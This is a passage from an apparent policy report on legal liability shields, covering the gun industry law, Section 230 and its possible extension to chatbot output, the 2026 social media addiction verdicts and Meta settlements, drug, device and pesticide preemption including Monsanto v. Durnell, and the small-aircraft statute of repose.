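Giffords (2025), a gun-control group, points to the rise in gun deaths from 30,694 in 2005 to 46,728 in 2023. Adjusted for population, the rate rose from about 10.4 to 14 per 100,000 people. But it was still about 10.5 in 2014, nine years after the Act, and most of the increase came later, much of it during the pandemic. More than half of the deaths are suicides, and the city suits were mostly not about suicide.

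Accidental deaths would be a better test of gun design, and they fell instead, from 789 in 2005 to about 500 a year in the late 2010s. They had already been falling for decades before the Act, as fewer households kept guns and emergency care improved. Nobody has worked out whether they would have fallen faster if makers had still faced suits like the Gustafsons'.

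## Internet platforms

In 1996, Congress protected websites with a single 26-word sentence, Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act. The gun industry's protection from lawsuits, passed nine years later, is more detailed and has six exceptions. Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service," a term that covers nearly every website, as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The rule overrides inconsistent state law, including state injury claims, and Congress set up no fund for victims.

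### How one sentence became a broad immunity

Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, separates publishers from distributors. A newspaper is liable for what it prints, but a bookshop is liable only if it knew or should have known what a book contained. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop because it did not review the posts on its forums. In 1995 a New York state judge ruled on a case against its rival Prodigy, where a user had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board. Because Prodigy screened posts and removed some offensive ones, the judge treated it like a newspaper and held it responsible for the posts it left up.

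Together, the two rulings rewarded companies for not monitoring what users posted. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur*, Congress passed Section 230 partly to undo the Prodigy ruling. Section 230(c)(2) protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Judges could have read the first clause as leaving websites liable, as bookshops are, for harmful material they knew about. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) largely ruled out that reading. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. He received death threats and a flood of angry calls. Zeran argued that AOL had a distributor's duty to him once he had complained. The Fourth Circuit disagreed,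 reasoning that distributors are also publishers, so the clause protects them even when they know about a harmful post. The judges thought that no service could screen millions of posts, and that a service facing liability might severely restrict what people could say.

Other courts followed *Zeran* and applied it well beyond defamation. Housing groups sued Roommates.com, a site that matches people looking for shared housing, for discrimination. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then asked for their preferences in a roommate on the same points. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the questionnaire, because the company had written it. But it did protect the company from claims over the "Additional Comments" box, where users added discriminatory remarks. A person turned away by such a remark could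 sue its author but not the site, so the site's q was zero no matter how many complaints it ignored. Losing the immunity only lets a case continue, and Roommates.com won in 2012, when the same court held that housing discrimination law does not cover the choice of a roommate.

### The executive's changing position

With vaccines and guns, the Justice Department defended the shield. Its record on Section 230 is more mixed.

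In 2016, the First Circuit held that Section 230 protected Backpage, a classified advertising site, from a lawsuit by women who had been trafficked as teenagers. The women had sued over the way Backpage ran its "Escorts" section, alleging that it accepted anonymous payments and stripped identifying data from photographs, which made the crimes harder to trace. The court held that these were a publisher's choices about content. In 2018, Congress responded by passing the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which President Trump signed. The law opened websites to certain civil and criminal claims over sex trafficking and prostitution.

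Trump next tried to narrow the immunity in May 2020, two days after Twitter attached fact-check labels to his posts about postal voting. He signed an executive order asking for rules that would reduce the protection for sites that removed or labelled posts. The order had little to do with safety, and the rules would have weakened the part of the law that Congress wrote to encourage moderation. The Federal Communications Commission never adopted any, and President Biden revoked the order a year later.

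The Biden administration addressed platforms' recommendations in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American, died in the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. Her family sued Google under the Antiterrorism Act, claiming that YouTube had hosted Islamic State recruitment videos and recommended them to likely viewers. In December 2022 the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that Section 230 protected Google from liability for failing to remove the videos, even if it knew about them, but not for recommending them, because a recommendation was YouTube's own conduct. The department also said that the Backpage decision had been wrong and that Section 230 does not cover some claims about a platform's design.

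The department's concession to the family was limited. It added that the family would still have to prove every element of their terrorism claim, without relying on the fact that the videos were on YouTube. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, sided with Google on the legal question, arguing that Section 230 covers recommendations and that only Congress should change this.

The department said it was concerned because reading the immunity too broadly would hamper "both private plaintiffs and federal agencies" in enforcing federal statutes. Four years later, in Southaven, it tried to stop private plaintiffs from enforcing a federal statute. The two positions can be reconciled, since the department may want private enforcement to exist while keeping a veto over it. But they put very different pressure on companies.

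In May 2023 the Supreme Court vacated the *Gonzalez* judgment without deciding what Section 230 means. The same day, it ruled in a companion case against Twitter that similar facts did not amount to aiding terrorism. The government's brief therefore did not change the law, and plaintiffs had to test its argument in the lower courts.

### Claims about design

Plaintiffs have found a way around Section 230, which generally shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Snapchat once offered a filter that showed a user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, hit a tree. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the parents sue, because Snap could have met its duty to design a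 reasonably safe product without removing or altering anything a user had posted.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further. TikTok's "For You" page had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she died trying it. The Third Circuit reasoned that a platform's algorithmic choice of videos is its own expression, and that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's expression. The Second Circuit had held the opposite in a 2019 case about Facebook and Hamas, so whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations depends on where the plaintiff sues.

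*Lemmon* is the safer precedent for plaintiffs because a speed filter works the same way whatever the user films, while a recommendation does harm mainly because of what is in the video. State courts have since applied the design theory to features that keep teenagers scrolling. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) reports that in April the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's suit over Instagram proceed.

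### The 2026 trials

Plaintiffs had by then filed thousands of cases claiming that social media companies had designed their products to be addictive. More than 3,000 were grouped together in California's state courts and more than 3,000 in federal court. Judges chose a few as "bellwethers", test cases whose verdicts help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

The first case reached a Los Angeles jury in February. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since she was a small child. On March 25, the jury found Meta and Google responsible for her depression and anxiety and awarded her $3 million in compensation, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict,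 and Meta appealed in July.

A $6 million verdict means little to either company, but if each of the 3,000 cases in the California group were worth as much, the total would be $18 billion. That is why the companies have avoided a second verdict by settling. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled with the next plaintiffs on the eve of trial, most recently in early November. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes the law professor Eric Goldman's complaint that when test cases settle, no one learns what the others are worth. The terms are also confidential, so other companies don't learn how much was paid.

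In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Facebook and Instagram were also a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) required Meta to put a further $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people, and to change its products for five years. Meta has said it will appeal.

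Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claim, because the claim concerned features rather than posts. He agreed that autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms help make the apps hard to put down, but he did not order Meta to change them. Changing them would affect how users see other people's posts, which might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. It would also burden Meta while its rivals kept using the same features. He compared the state's request on algorithms to "putting the factory in receivership in order to abate its pollution".

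### The states' settlement with Meta

On August 18, four states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland on behalf of a larger group. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. About $12 billion of that is guaranteed (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The rest is due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable restrictions and payments. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars (Fortune, 2026, *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*), so Meta will pay a small part of what it risked, spread over ten years.

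The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the product changes. The table compares the main ones with the New Mexico order.

| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Overnight | No notifications from 10pm to 7am | The same by default, and no access from midnight to 6am unless a parent allows it |
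| School hours | No notifications | No notifications by default |
| Counts of likes | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden |
| Recommendation algorithm | No change | Teenagers may choose a feed that isn't personalised |
| Endless scrolling | No change | No change |
| Checking | Meta reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor, whose reports appear to be confidential |

The states got more by bargaining than New Mexico's judge thought he could order. A company can agree to offer a different feed whether or not Section 230 would let a court impose one. Section 230's immunity still affected the agreement because Meta knew which orders a judge would hesitate to make.

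Meta also dealt with the competition problem that had worried Biedscheid. If its rivals accept equivalent rules, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block grows to nine hours. This gives Meta a reason to lobby for regulation of the whole industry. It published an open letter within hours of settling, urging YouTube and TikTok to join.

Seven weeks later, eight states sued OpenAI with claims that, as Bernard and Hendrix note, closely resemble those against Meta.

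### What the immunity did to safety work

Platforms moderated a great deal without any threat of damages. Facebook said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on it. YouTube expanded its review staff after large advertisers left in 2017 because their commercials had run beside extremist videos. Section 230 probably helped by removing a penalty for taking care, which litigation shields rarely do. Under the Prodigy ruling, hiring reviewers would have made a company easier to sue.

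But companies can also withdraw protections they adopted voluntarily. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on speech, and people harmed by posts that stayed up as a result could not have sued Meta over them.

Advertisers can see a platform's posts but not its friend suggestions, and features that keep teenagers on an app longer earn more money. The New Mexico evidence suggests that the commercial incentive to protect users failed in this area. A 2019 internal Meta study found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sex. In a 2020 chat, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. Meta knew about the danger years before any state sued, and the jury and the judge both found that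 it had not told the public enough.

Platforms made some changes after suits got past the immunity. Snap dropped its speed filter in June 2021, a month after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, though it said hardly anyone used the feature. Biedscheid found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for teenagers during the New Mexico case. Meta also faced a whistleblower's disclosures and bills in Congress in those years, so the improvements can't be attributed to the suits alone. The August settlement, however, clearly resulted from the litigation, and courts can enforce its terms. It is not yet known whether shorter hours and hidden like counts will improve anyone's mental health.

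FOSTA is the closest thing to an experiment in removing the immunity for one kind of content, and it went badly. Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including ordinary dating ads, within days of Congress passing the bill. The judges in *Zeran* had predicted that websites would respond this way to liability for their users' words. Congress's Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new penalty for aggravated cases only once. It also found that sites had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to get. The government had seized Backpage under older laws, days before Trump signed FOSTA.

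The evidence of harm is weaker but worrying. Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers, surveyed about a hundred people who sold sex and used the internet. Almost three quarters said their income had become less stable after FOSTA, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The collective recruited its own respondents and had no comparison group. The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp had earlier compared cities as Craigslist opened its erotic services section in each, and estimated that murders of women fell by 10% to 17%. That seems too large, since sex workers are a small share of women who are murdered, but safer ways of screening clients could plausibly save some lives.

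FOSTA's results are evidence against making platforms liable for what users post. They are much weaker evidence against liability for a platform's design, because Snap could avoid a design claim by removing a filter, whereas Craigslist could avoid liability for users' posts only by removing speech.

### Text that a chatbot writes

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that "another" provider created. It defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI's system creates at least part of any sentence ChatGPT composes, which is the main argument against immunity. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at the *Gonzalez* hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, also oppose extending it to chatbots.

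The argument for immunity is that a model learned its language from other people's writing and replies only to what a user asks. Courts have protected automated tools that rearrange other people's words. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google after a search result ran together two entries from a legal index, making it seem that a man had been accused of indecency with a child. But every word of that result came from someone else's page. A developer has a fair claim to the same protection when its chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory article, but when the chatbot invents the accusation, the victim has no other author to sue. Summaries fall between these two cases and are likely to cause the most trouble.

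The reasoning in *Zeran* applies only partly to AI developers. A developer can't check every reply its model gives, just as AOL couldn't check every post. But AOL chose whether to keep or delete other people's posts, while a developer trains the model, tests it and decides when to release it, and liability is supposed to influence those decisions.

No appeals court appears to have settled the question. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) still called it one of first impression, meaning that judges have no precedent on it. The nearest rulings concern platforms that use AI. In December 2024, a federal judge in California held that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), another judge in the same district let a suit over advertisements continue because Meta's generative tools might have contributed enough to the ads to make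 Meta one of their creators. That ruling decided only whether the claim could proceed, and it binds no other court.

In the New Mexico case, Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexual exchanges with minors. He found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that users would misuse the chatbots. He did not mention Section 230 in that part of the order, although it was one of his reasons for not ordering changes to the recommendation algorithms.

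Developers have been hesitant to use Section 230 as a defence. Character.AI did not raise it in *Garcia* (Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI did in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. The hesitancy may be partly because Section 230 requires a company to call the output somebody else's information, while claiming the First Amendment for itself requires it to call the output its own expression. TikTok lost its immunity in *Anderson* because the court treated its output as its own expression. A developer can plead both defences in the alternative, or rely on its users' right to receive information, as Character.AI did.

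Congress could pass a short law to settle whether Section 230 covers chatbots. In 2023 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to remove the protection from claims involving generative AI. That December, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote. The bill's wording was broad enough that a website might have lost protection for using AI to filter out abuse, which would have brought back the Prodigy problem. A narrower bill could exclude only text that the defendant's own model wrote. Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham have proposed repealing all of Section 230 after a delay. That would remove any doubt about chatbots, but it would also expose every website to suits over its users' posts, as FOSTA did for sex trafficking.

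## Drugs, medical devices and pesticides

The Justice Department's brief in *Gonzalez* left the law on websites unchanged, but its briefs have had more influence in suits over drugs, medical devices and pesticides. Companies cannot sell many of these products until a federal agency has approved them. The dispute is usually about preemption, which here means whether the FDA's or EPA's approval of a product and its label prevents a state jury from holding the company liable for leaving out a warning. The department has argued both sides, and its position has often changed with the president.

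### The FDA's changing view of injury suits

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Clinton administration backed a Florida woman whose pacemaker had failed, and the Supreme Court let her sue. A year later the FDA's chief counsel, Margaret Jane Porter, wrote that federal approval and state liability each provided "a significant, yet distinct, layer of consumer protection". The FDA reviews a drug mainly before it goes on sale, when perhaps a few thousand patients have tried it, and lawsuits can reveal harms that appear later.

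Under George W. Bush, the government began to side with manufacturers. In 2002 it supported Pfizer against the widow of a man who had killed himself days after starting the antidepressant Zoloft, arguing that the science did not support a suicide warning and that adding one would have made the label misleading. Two years later the FDA ordered a prominent warning on antidepressants about suicidal thoughts in children and teenagers, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. The FDA had changed its view of the evidence within two years of the brief, though the warning did not cover men the age of the widow's husband and so doesn't prove her right.

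The government had a serious reason for its new position. Companies that fear jury verdicts tend to add too many warnings, which can scare patients away from useful drugs or hide important risks among trivial ones.

In January 2006 the FDA issued a rule on the layout of drug labels. In the preamble, which explains the rule but isn't part of its binding text, the agency claimed that its approval of a label preempted most state claims over missing warnings. The FDA had told the states in its 2000 draft that the rule would not preempt their laws, so they had no reason to object. In May 2009 President Obama told federal agencies to stop claiming preemption in preambles unless the binding text also included it, and to review the claims they had made over the previous ten years.

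### What the government argued and what the Court held

The table covers eight Supreme Court cases since 2000 on whether federal law blocked an injury or damage suit. It includes two car cases because the Court treated federal briefs most favourably in those.

| Case | Government's position on the suit | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Geier v. Honda* (2000) | Block it | Blocked, 5–4 | Regulators wanted a mix of safety devices |
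| *Bates v. Dow* (2005) | Block it | Allowed in part | Federal law blocks only state duties that differ from its own |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Block it | Blocked, 8–1 | Congress wrote a preemption clause, and the FDA had approved the device |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Block it | Allowed, 6–3 | The company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA |
| *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) | Allow it | Allowed, 8–0 | Regulators gave a choice of seat belts mainly to save money |
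| *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) | Allow it | Blocked, 5–4 | Generic drug makers could not change their labels alone |
| *Mutual v. Bartlett* (2013) | Block it | Blocked, 5–4 | The maker could not lawfully change the drug or its label |
| *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) | Block it | Blocked, 7–2 | The EPA had approved the label, and the maker had to use it |

*Geier* and *Williamson* involved the same federal standard for protecting people in crashes. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had no airbag. The standard let manufacturers choose among airbags, automatic belts and other devices, and required such devices in only some of that year's cars. The Clinton administration told the Court that regulators had wanted a mix of devices introduced gradually, partly because drivers might have resisted having the same device in every car. Five justices agreed that a jury could not hold Honda liable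 for a choice the standard allowed.

Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt with no shoulder strap. As in *Geier*, the standard gave the carmaker a choice, but the Obama administration said that regulators had allowed the cheaper belt only because the better one did not seem worth its cost. All eight justices who took part let the family sue. Justice Breyer wrote the Court's opinion in both cases and gave weight to the government's account each time. The government's brief may have changed the outcome of *Geier*, which was decided by one vote, but it can't have done so in *Williamson*.

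Since *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the weight judges give an agency's opinion has depended on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned, and whether it has been consistent. A formal regulation counts for more, because an agency adopts it under authority from Congress, usually after public comment.

The 2006 preamble failed these tests in *Levine*. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected the nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method that its label did not forbid. Justice John Paul Stevens called the FDA's claim of preemption "inherently suspect" because the states had no chance to comment on it. He also gave the department's brief no deference because it differed from the FDA's earlier account of its own system.

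In *Riegel*, a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. Justice Scalia wrote that the Court did not need the government's view because the medical device statute was clear. He conceded that the FDA's change of position might otherwise have reduced the weight of that view. *Riegel* and *Levine* had different results mostly because Congress wrote a preemption clause for devices but not for prescription drugs.

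In *Mensing*, the Supreme Court relied on part of a government brief supporting the plaintiff to rule against her. Gladys Mensing had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug for years. The Obama administration argued that her suit should continue because the company could have asked the FDA to change the label for every version of the drug. The Court accepted the FDA's explanation that a generic's label must match the brand's, but concluded from it that the company could not have obeyed both federal and state law. Justice Thomas wrote that judges defer to an agency on what its rules mean, but not on whether those rules preempt state law.

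In counts from the second half of the twentieth century, the side the Solicitor General supported as an amicus won roughly 70% to 75% of the time. This rate overstates the effect of the briefs, because the office can choose the stronger side and because parties who bring cases to the Supreme Court win about two thirds of them anyway. In the table, the government's side won five of eight cases.

### The government's changes of side over Roundup

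The weedkiller Roundup long relied on glyphosate, which the EPA has since 1991 rated unlikely to cause cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic. The two ratings conflict less than they seem to, because the international agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while the EPA also estimates the risk at the doses people receive. Lawsuits followed, and Monsanto (2026), the manufacturer, which Bayer bought in 2018, told the Supreme Court that more than 100,000 people had sued over the lack of a cancer warning.

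The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In 1999 the Justice Department told California's highest court that the statute did not bar farmers' damage claims. The department argued the opposite in *Bates*, a later suit over a weedkiller that had damaged peanut crops, and the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out the change. A brief by former EPA officials (2026) cites the 1999 filing and another from 2022, when the department changed sides again.

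The 2022 filing concerned Edwin Hardeman, a Californian with cancer who had won $25 million from Monsanto. The first Trump administration supported Monsanto in the Ninth Circuit in 2019. When the Supreme Court asked for the government's view, the Biden administration's Solicitor General, Elizabeth Prelogar, supported Hardeman. According to Legal Newsline, neither the EPA nor the Agriculture Department signed her brief, a departure from normal practice. An industry-side commentary, Law360's *Justices Should Give Feds Roundup Amicus Little Weight*, objected that the government had abandoned a position it had vigorously defended less than three years earlier. The Court declined to hear Monsanto's appeal, as Prelogar had advised.

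In December 2025 the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that it had "returned to its previous position", citing the change in administration and a 2024 ruling for Monsanto by the Third Circuit, which had split the appeals courts. It advised the justices to hear John Durnell's case, and they did. The split might have persuaded them without the advice, but the Court followed the government's recommendation both times, and the second recommendation led to the end of most warning claims over Roundup.

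### Monsanto v. Durnell

Durnell, a Missouri man, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, after using Roundup for about 20 years. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (2026), which EPA lawyers also signed, the government warned of a "State-by-State cacophony" in which each state or jury could choose its own warnings. Texas, Florida and Ohio, all with Republican attorneys general, opposed the Trump administration in the Office of the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Amici Curiae States of Texas, Florida, and Ohio* (2026).

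The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) on June 25, in an opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He started from the settled rule that a duty enforced through damages counts as a state "requirement". The EPA must find that a pesticide label contains every necessary health warning before approving it, and the company must then use that label until the EPA approves another. The approved label was therefore a federal requirement, and Durnell's claim would have added to it. Kavanaugh thought *Riegel* settled the matter, because the device statute's clause is nearly identical.

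Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. The statute separately forbids selling a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning, and it does not allow EPA registration as a defence. She read Missouri's duty to warn as the same rule, so a jury could enforce it. She considered the EPA's approval good but not conclusive evidence that a label is adequate.

Kavanaugh did not mention that the government had changed sides more than once. He relied on its lawyers mainly for facts about how the EPA operates, as the Court had relied on the FDA in *Mensing*. They told the justices that a company needs the EPA's approval to add a cancer warning, and that the EPA does not punish companies for using an approved label. Jackson cited records against both statements. The EPA had let companies, including a Bayer subsidiary, add state-specific cancer warnings without prior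 approval at least six times. In 2000 it had also penalised Monsanto over a Roundup label it had approved a year earlier, because the label did not warn that the product could leak onto the user. A brief's description of an agency's practice is worth checking against the agency's own files, particularly when the government has just changed sides.

### The effect on pending suits

Bayer's shares rose almost 19% on the day of the ruling, their biggest gain since 2003 (Feeley and Wind, 2026, *Bayer's Supreme Court Win in Roundup Case No 'Silver Bullet'*). The litigation had already cost the company more than $10 billion. The law firm Dechert concludes that the remaining Roundup plaintiffs should not be able to proceed with failure-to-warn claims. Another firm, Bergeson & Campbell, thinks some claims of defective design, negligent testing, fraud or breach of warranty may survive. These will be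 harder to win, since most cases centred on a missing warning. States can still ban a pesticide, so Missouri could ban Roundup even though it could not make Monsanto pay Durnell for the missing warning.

Most claimants will be paid through a settlement. As of mid-October 2025, according to OFI Magazine, Bayer faced about 65,000 unresolved Roundup claims, and another 132,000 had been settled or found ineligible. In February 2026, with the Supreme Court case pending, Bayer's *Monsanto announces Roundup™ class settlement agreement to resolve current and future claims* (2026) offered up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years. According to Farm Policy News, the average payment would be $165,000 for someone with long exposure and an aggressive cancer diagnosed before age 60, and $10,000 for a home user diagnosed at 78 or older.

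A court approved Bayer's Roundup settlement in November, according to Scripps News' *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* (2026). Bayer will therefore pay for claims that the Supreme Court has mostly blocked. Both sides negotiated without knowing how the justices would rule, but the government's support for Monsanto was already public. That support probably lowered what claimants could demand, though nobody can say by how much.

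Kavanaugh noted that Congress had put similar clauses in laws on non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and meat. If Congress made AI developers get federal approval for each advanced model and barred states from imposing different "requirements", courts following *Riegel* and *Durnell* would probably block many injury suits over approved models, even if the statute never mentioned lawsuits. A clause preserving common law remedies, like the one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, would help plaintiffs but might not be enough. The car safety statute in *Geier* had such a clause, but five justices still blocked the suit because it conflicted with the regulators' purpose.

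### Safety where courts blocked the suits

*Riegel* protects manufacturers only for devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which takes about 1,200 hours per device. A shorter review, for products similar to existing ones, takes about 20 hours. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices through premarket approval and cleared 3,148 through the shorter review. Makers of cleared devices, including most devices that use AI, can still face design claims. Limiting protection to the most closely reviewed devices fits the economists' argument about vaccines that ending liability does little harm if the regulator already demands enough care.

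But companies can alter an approved device through a quicker supplementary review. Medtronic used one for its Sprint Fidelis leads, thin wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart. Some of the wires fractured, which could cause painful, needless shocks or stop the device from working. Medtronic withdrew them in 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000. Judges then dismissed hundreds of suits because of *Riegel*, though Medtronic still paid $268 million in 2010 to settle. The case shows that premarket approval does not guarantee that every later version has had the full review. It can't show whether immunity made Medtronic less careful, because the withdrawal came before the ruling.

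Injury reports are a poor guide to *Riegel*'s effect. In 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists counted 1.7 million reported injuries and nearly 83,000 deaths linked to devices over ten years. But the total covers every kind of device, and a report doesn't prove that the device was at fault. The number of reports also depends on how much attention a device gets. The FDA received fewer than 1,000 reports about Essure, a metal coil for permanent sterilisation, in its first eleven years on the market. It received more than 25,000 over the next four, after patients had organised on Facebook. Judges dismissed many Essure claims but allowed some that accused Bayer of failing to report injuries to the FDA. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States in 2018, citing weak demand, and later agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to settle.

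*Mensing* left a gap in drug warnings. Generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, and when a brand-name company stops selling its version, no manufacturer can strengthen the label on its own. The advocacy group Public Citizen found 53 drugs that received the FDA's most serious type of warning between 2008 and early 2013, after generic versions were already on sale. Dangers can therefore emerge late in a drug's life, when the companies selling most of the pills have little reason to look for them, but the count doesn't show that warnings became worse after the 2011 decision.

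In 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic companies update their labels before seeking approval, which would also have exposed them to lawsuits again. Manufacturers objected to the cost and to possible conflicting labels, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2018. In 2017, California's highest court instead allowed people injured by a generic to sue the brand-name company that wrote the label. That gives a safety incentive to a company that can change the warning, but makes it pay for injuries from pills that a competitor sold.

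Roundup is the clearest case of lawsuits changing a product. Bayer removed glyphosate from the version it sells to American households, and *Bayer won its Roundup case* (Savage, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "exclusively to manage litigation risk and not because of any safety concerns". The change may not have made anyone safer. If the EPA is right that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, the lawsuits pushed Bayer away from a well-studied chemical, and some of the replacement products contain diquat, which is much more poisonous if swallowed.

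### Regulators and juries

David Herro, whose firm is one of Bayer's largest shareholders, told Feeley and Wind that regulators are better placed than juries to decide what is safe. A regulator employs scientists, sees data from every trial, and has to consider the people a product helps as well as those it hurts. Scalia wrote in *Riegel* that a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients the device saved are not in court.

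Roundup verdicts also varied widely. One California jury awarded a couple more than $2 billion, which a judge cut to about $87 million, while other juries found for Monsanto on similar evidence. At the *Durnell* argument, Durnell's lawyer said that federal law requires every state to apply the same legal rule but does not require every jury to find the same facts. Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied in his closing that under such a system "every jury is a new day", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit*.

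Some of these problems can be fixed without ending the suits. The Justice Department complained that the Missouri jury did not have to weigh Roundup's benefits, as the EPA must. But under *Bates*, a company can ask the judge to instruct jurors on the federal standard, and Jackson noted that Monsanto never asked. Judges can also reduce extreme awards, as the California judge did.

The main argument for keeping the suits is that regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. Stevens wrote in *Levine* that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers knew more about their own products. Kavanaugh answered that the EPA "does not sit in an information-free silo". Companies must report new evidence of harm, the EPA reviews each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition it to act. In 2022, however, the Ninth Circuit threw out the EPA's latest human-health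 finding on glyphosate and asked for a better explanation.

The Roundup suits also uncovered evidence that regulators had missed. In 2025 a toxicology journal retracted an influential 2000 review that found Roundup safe, after emails from the litigation suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit. Regulators had cited the review for years. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, and many other studies support the EPA's position. But regulators can't account for a company's role in research if they don't know about it.

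A legislature could try to keep both advantages by protecting only companies that tell the regulator everything. Michigan passed such a law for drug makers in 1996, with an exception for those that had withheld information from the FDA. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that injured people could generally use the exception only if the FDA itself had determined that the company deceived it. Plaintiffs therefore needed a finding from the same agency that the company had allegedly misled. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

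## Small aircraft and medical implants

The liability shields for guns, websites and approved drugs each covered a whole industry at once, so economists had little to compare that industry with. Two narrower federal laws from the 1990s made comparison possible. One protects makers of small aircraft, but only once a plane is 18 years old. The other protects companies that supply materials for medical implants.

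### Planes more than 18 years old

Light aircraft can fly for half a century. By the early 1990s Cessna, Beech and Piper had been building them for about sixty years, and a crash victim could sue over any plane the companies had ever sold. The cost of liability claims against the industry rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to figures that Polinsky and Shavell cite. Sales of new planes collapsed, Cessna and Beech stopped making small ones, and Piper went bankrupt.

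In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act. It bars most suits against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats more than 18 years after the plane was delivered to its first buyer. Each new part has its own 18-year limit. People who were not aboard, such as someone whose house a plane hits, can still sue. So can victims if the maker hid a danger from the federal aviation regulator. Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the Act because they wanted companies to build planes again, even though their own members would lose the right to sue. Cessna, Beech and Piper returned to the market.

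*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses the age limit to separate two effects that usually occur together. When a company's liability falls, it may build a less safe product, and its customers may take more care because they now bear more of the loss. When a 1976 Cessna turned 18, its owner lost the right to sue the maker, but the plane's design had been settled long before. Any sudden change in accidents at that age should therefore come from the people who owned and flew the plane.

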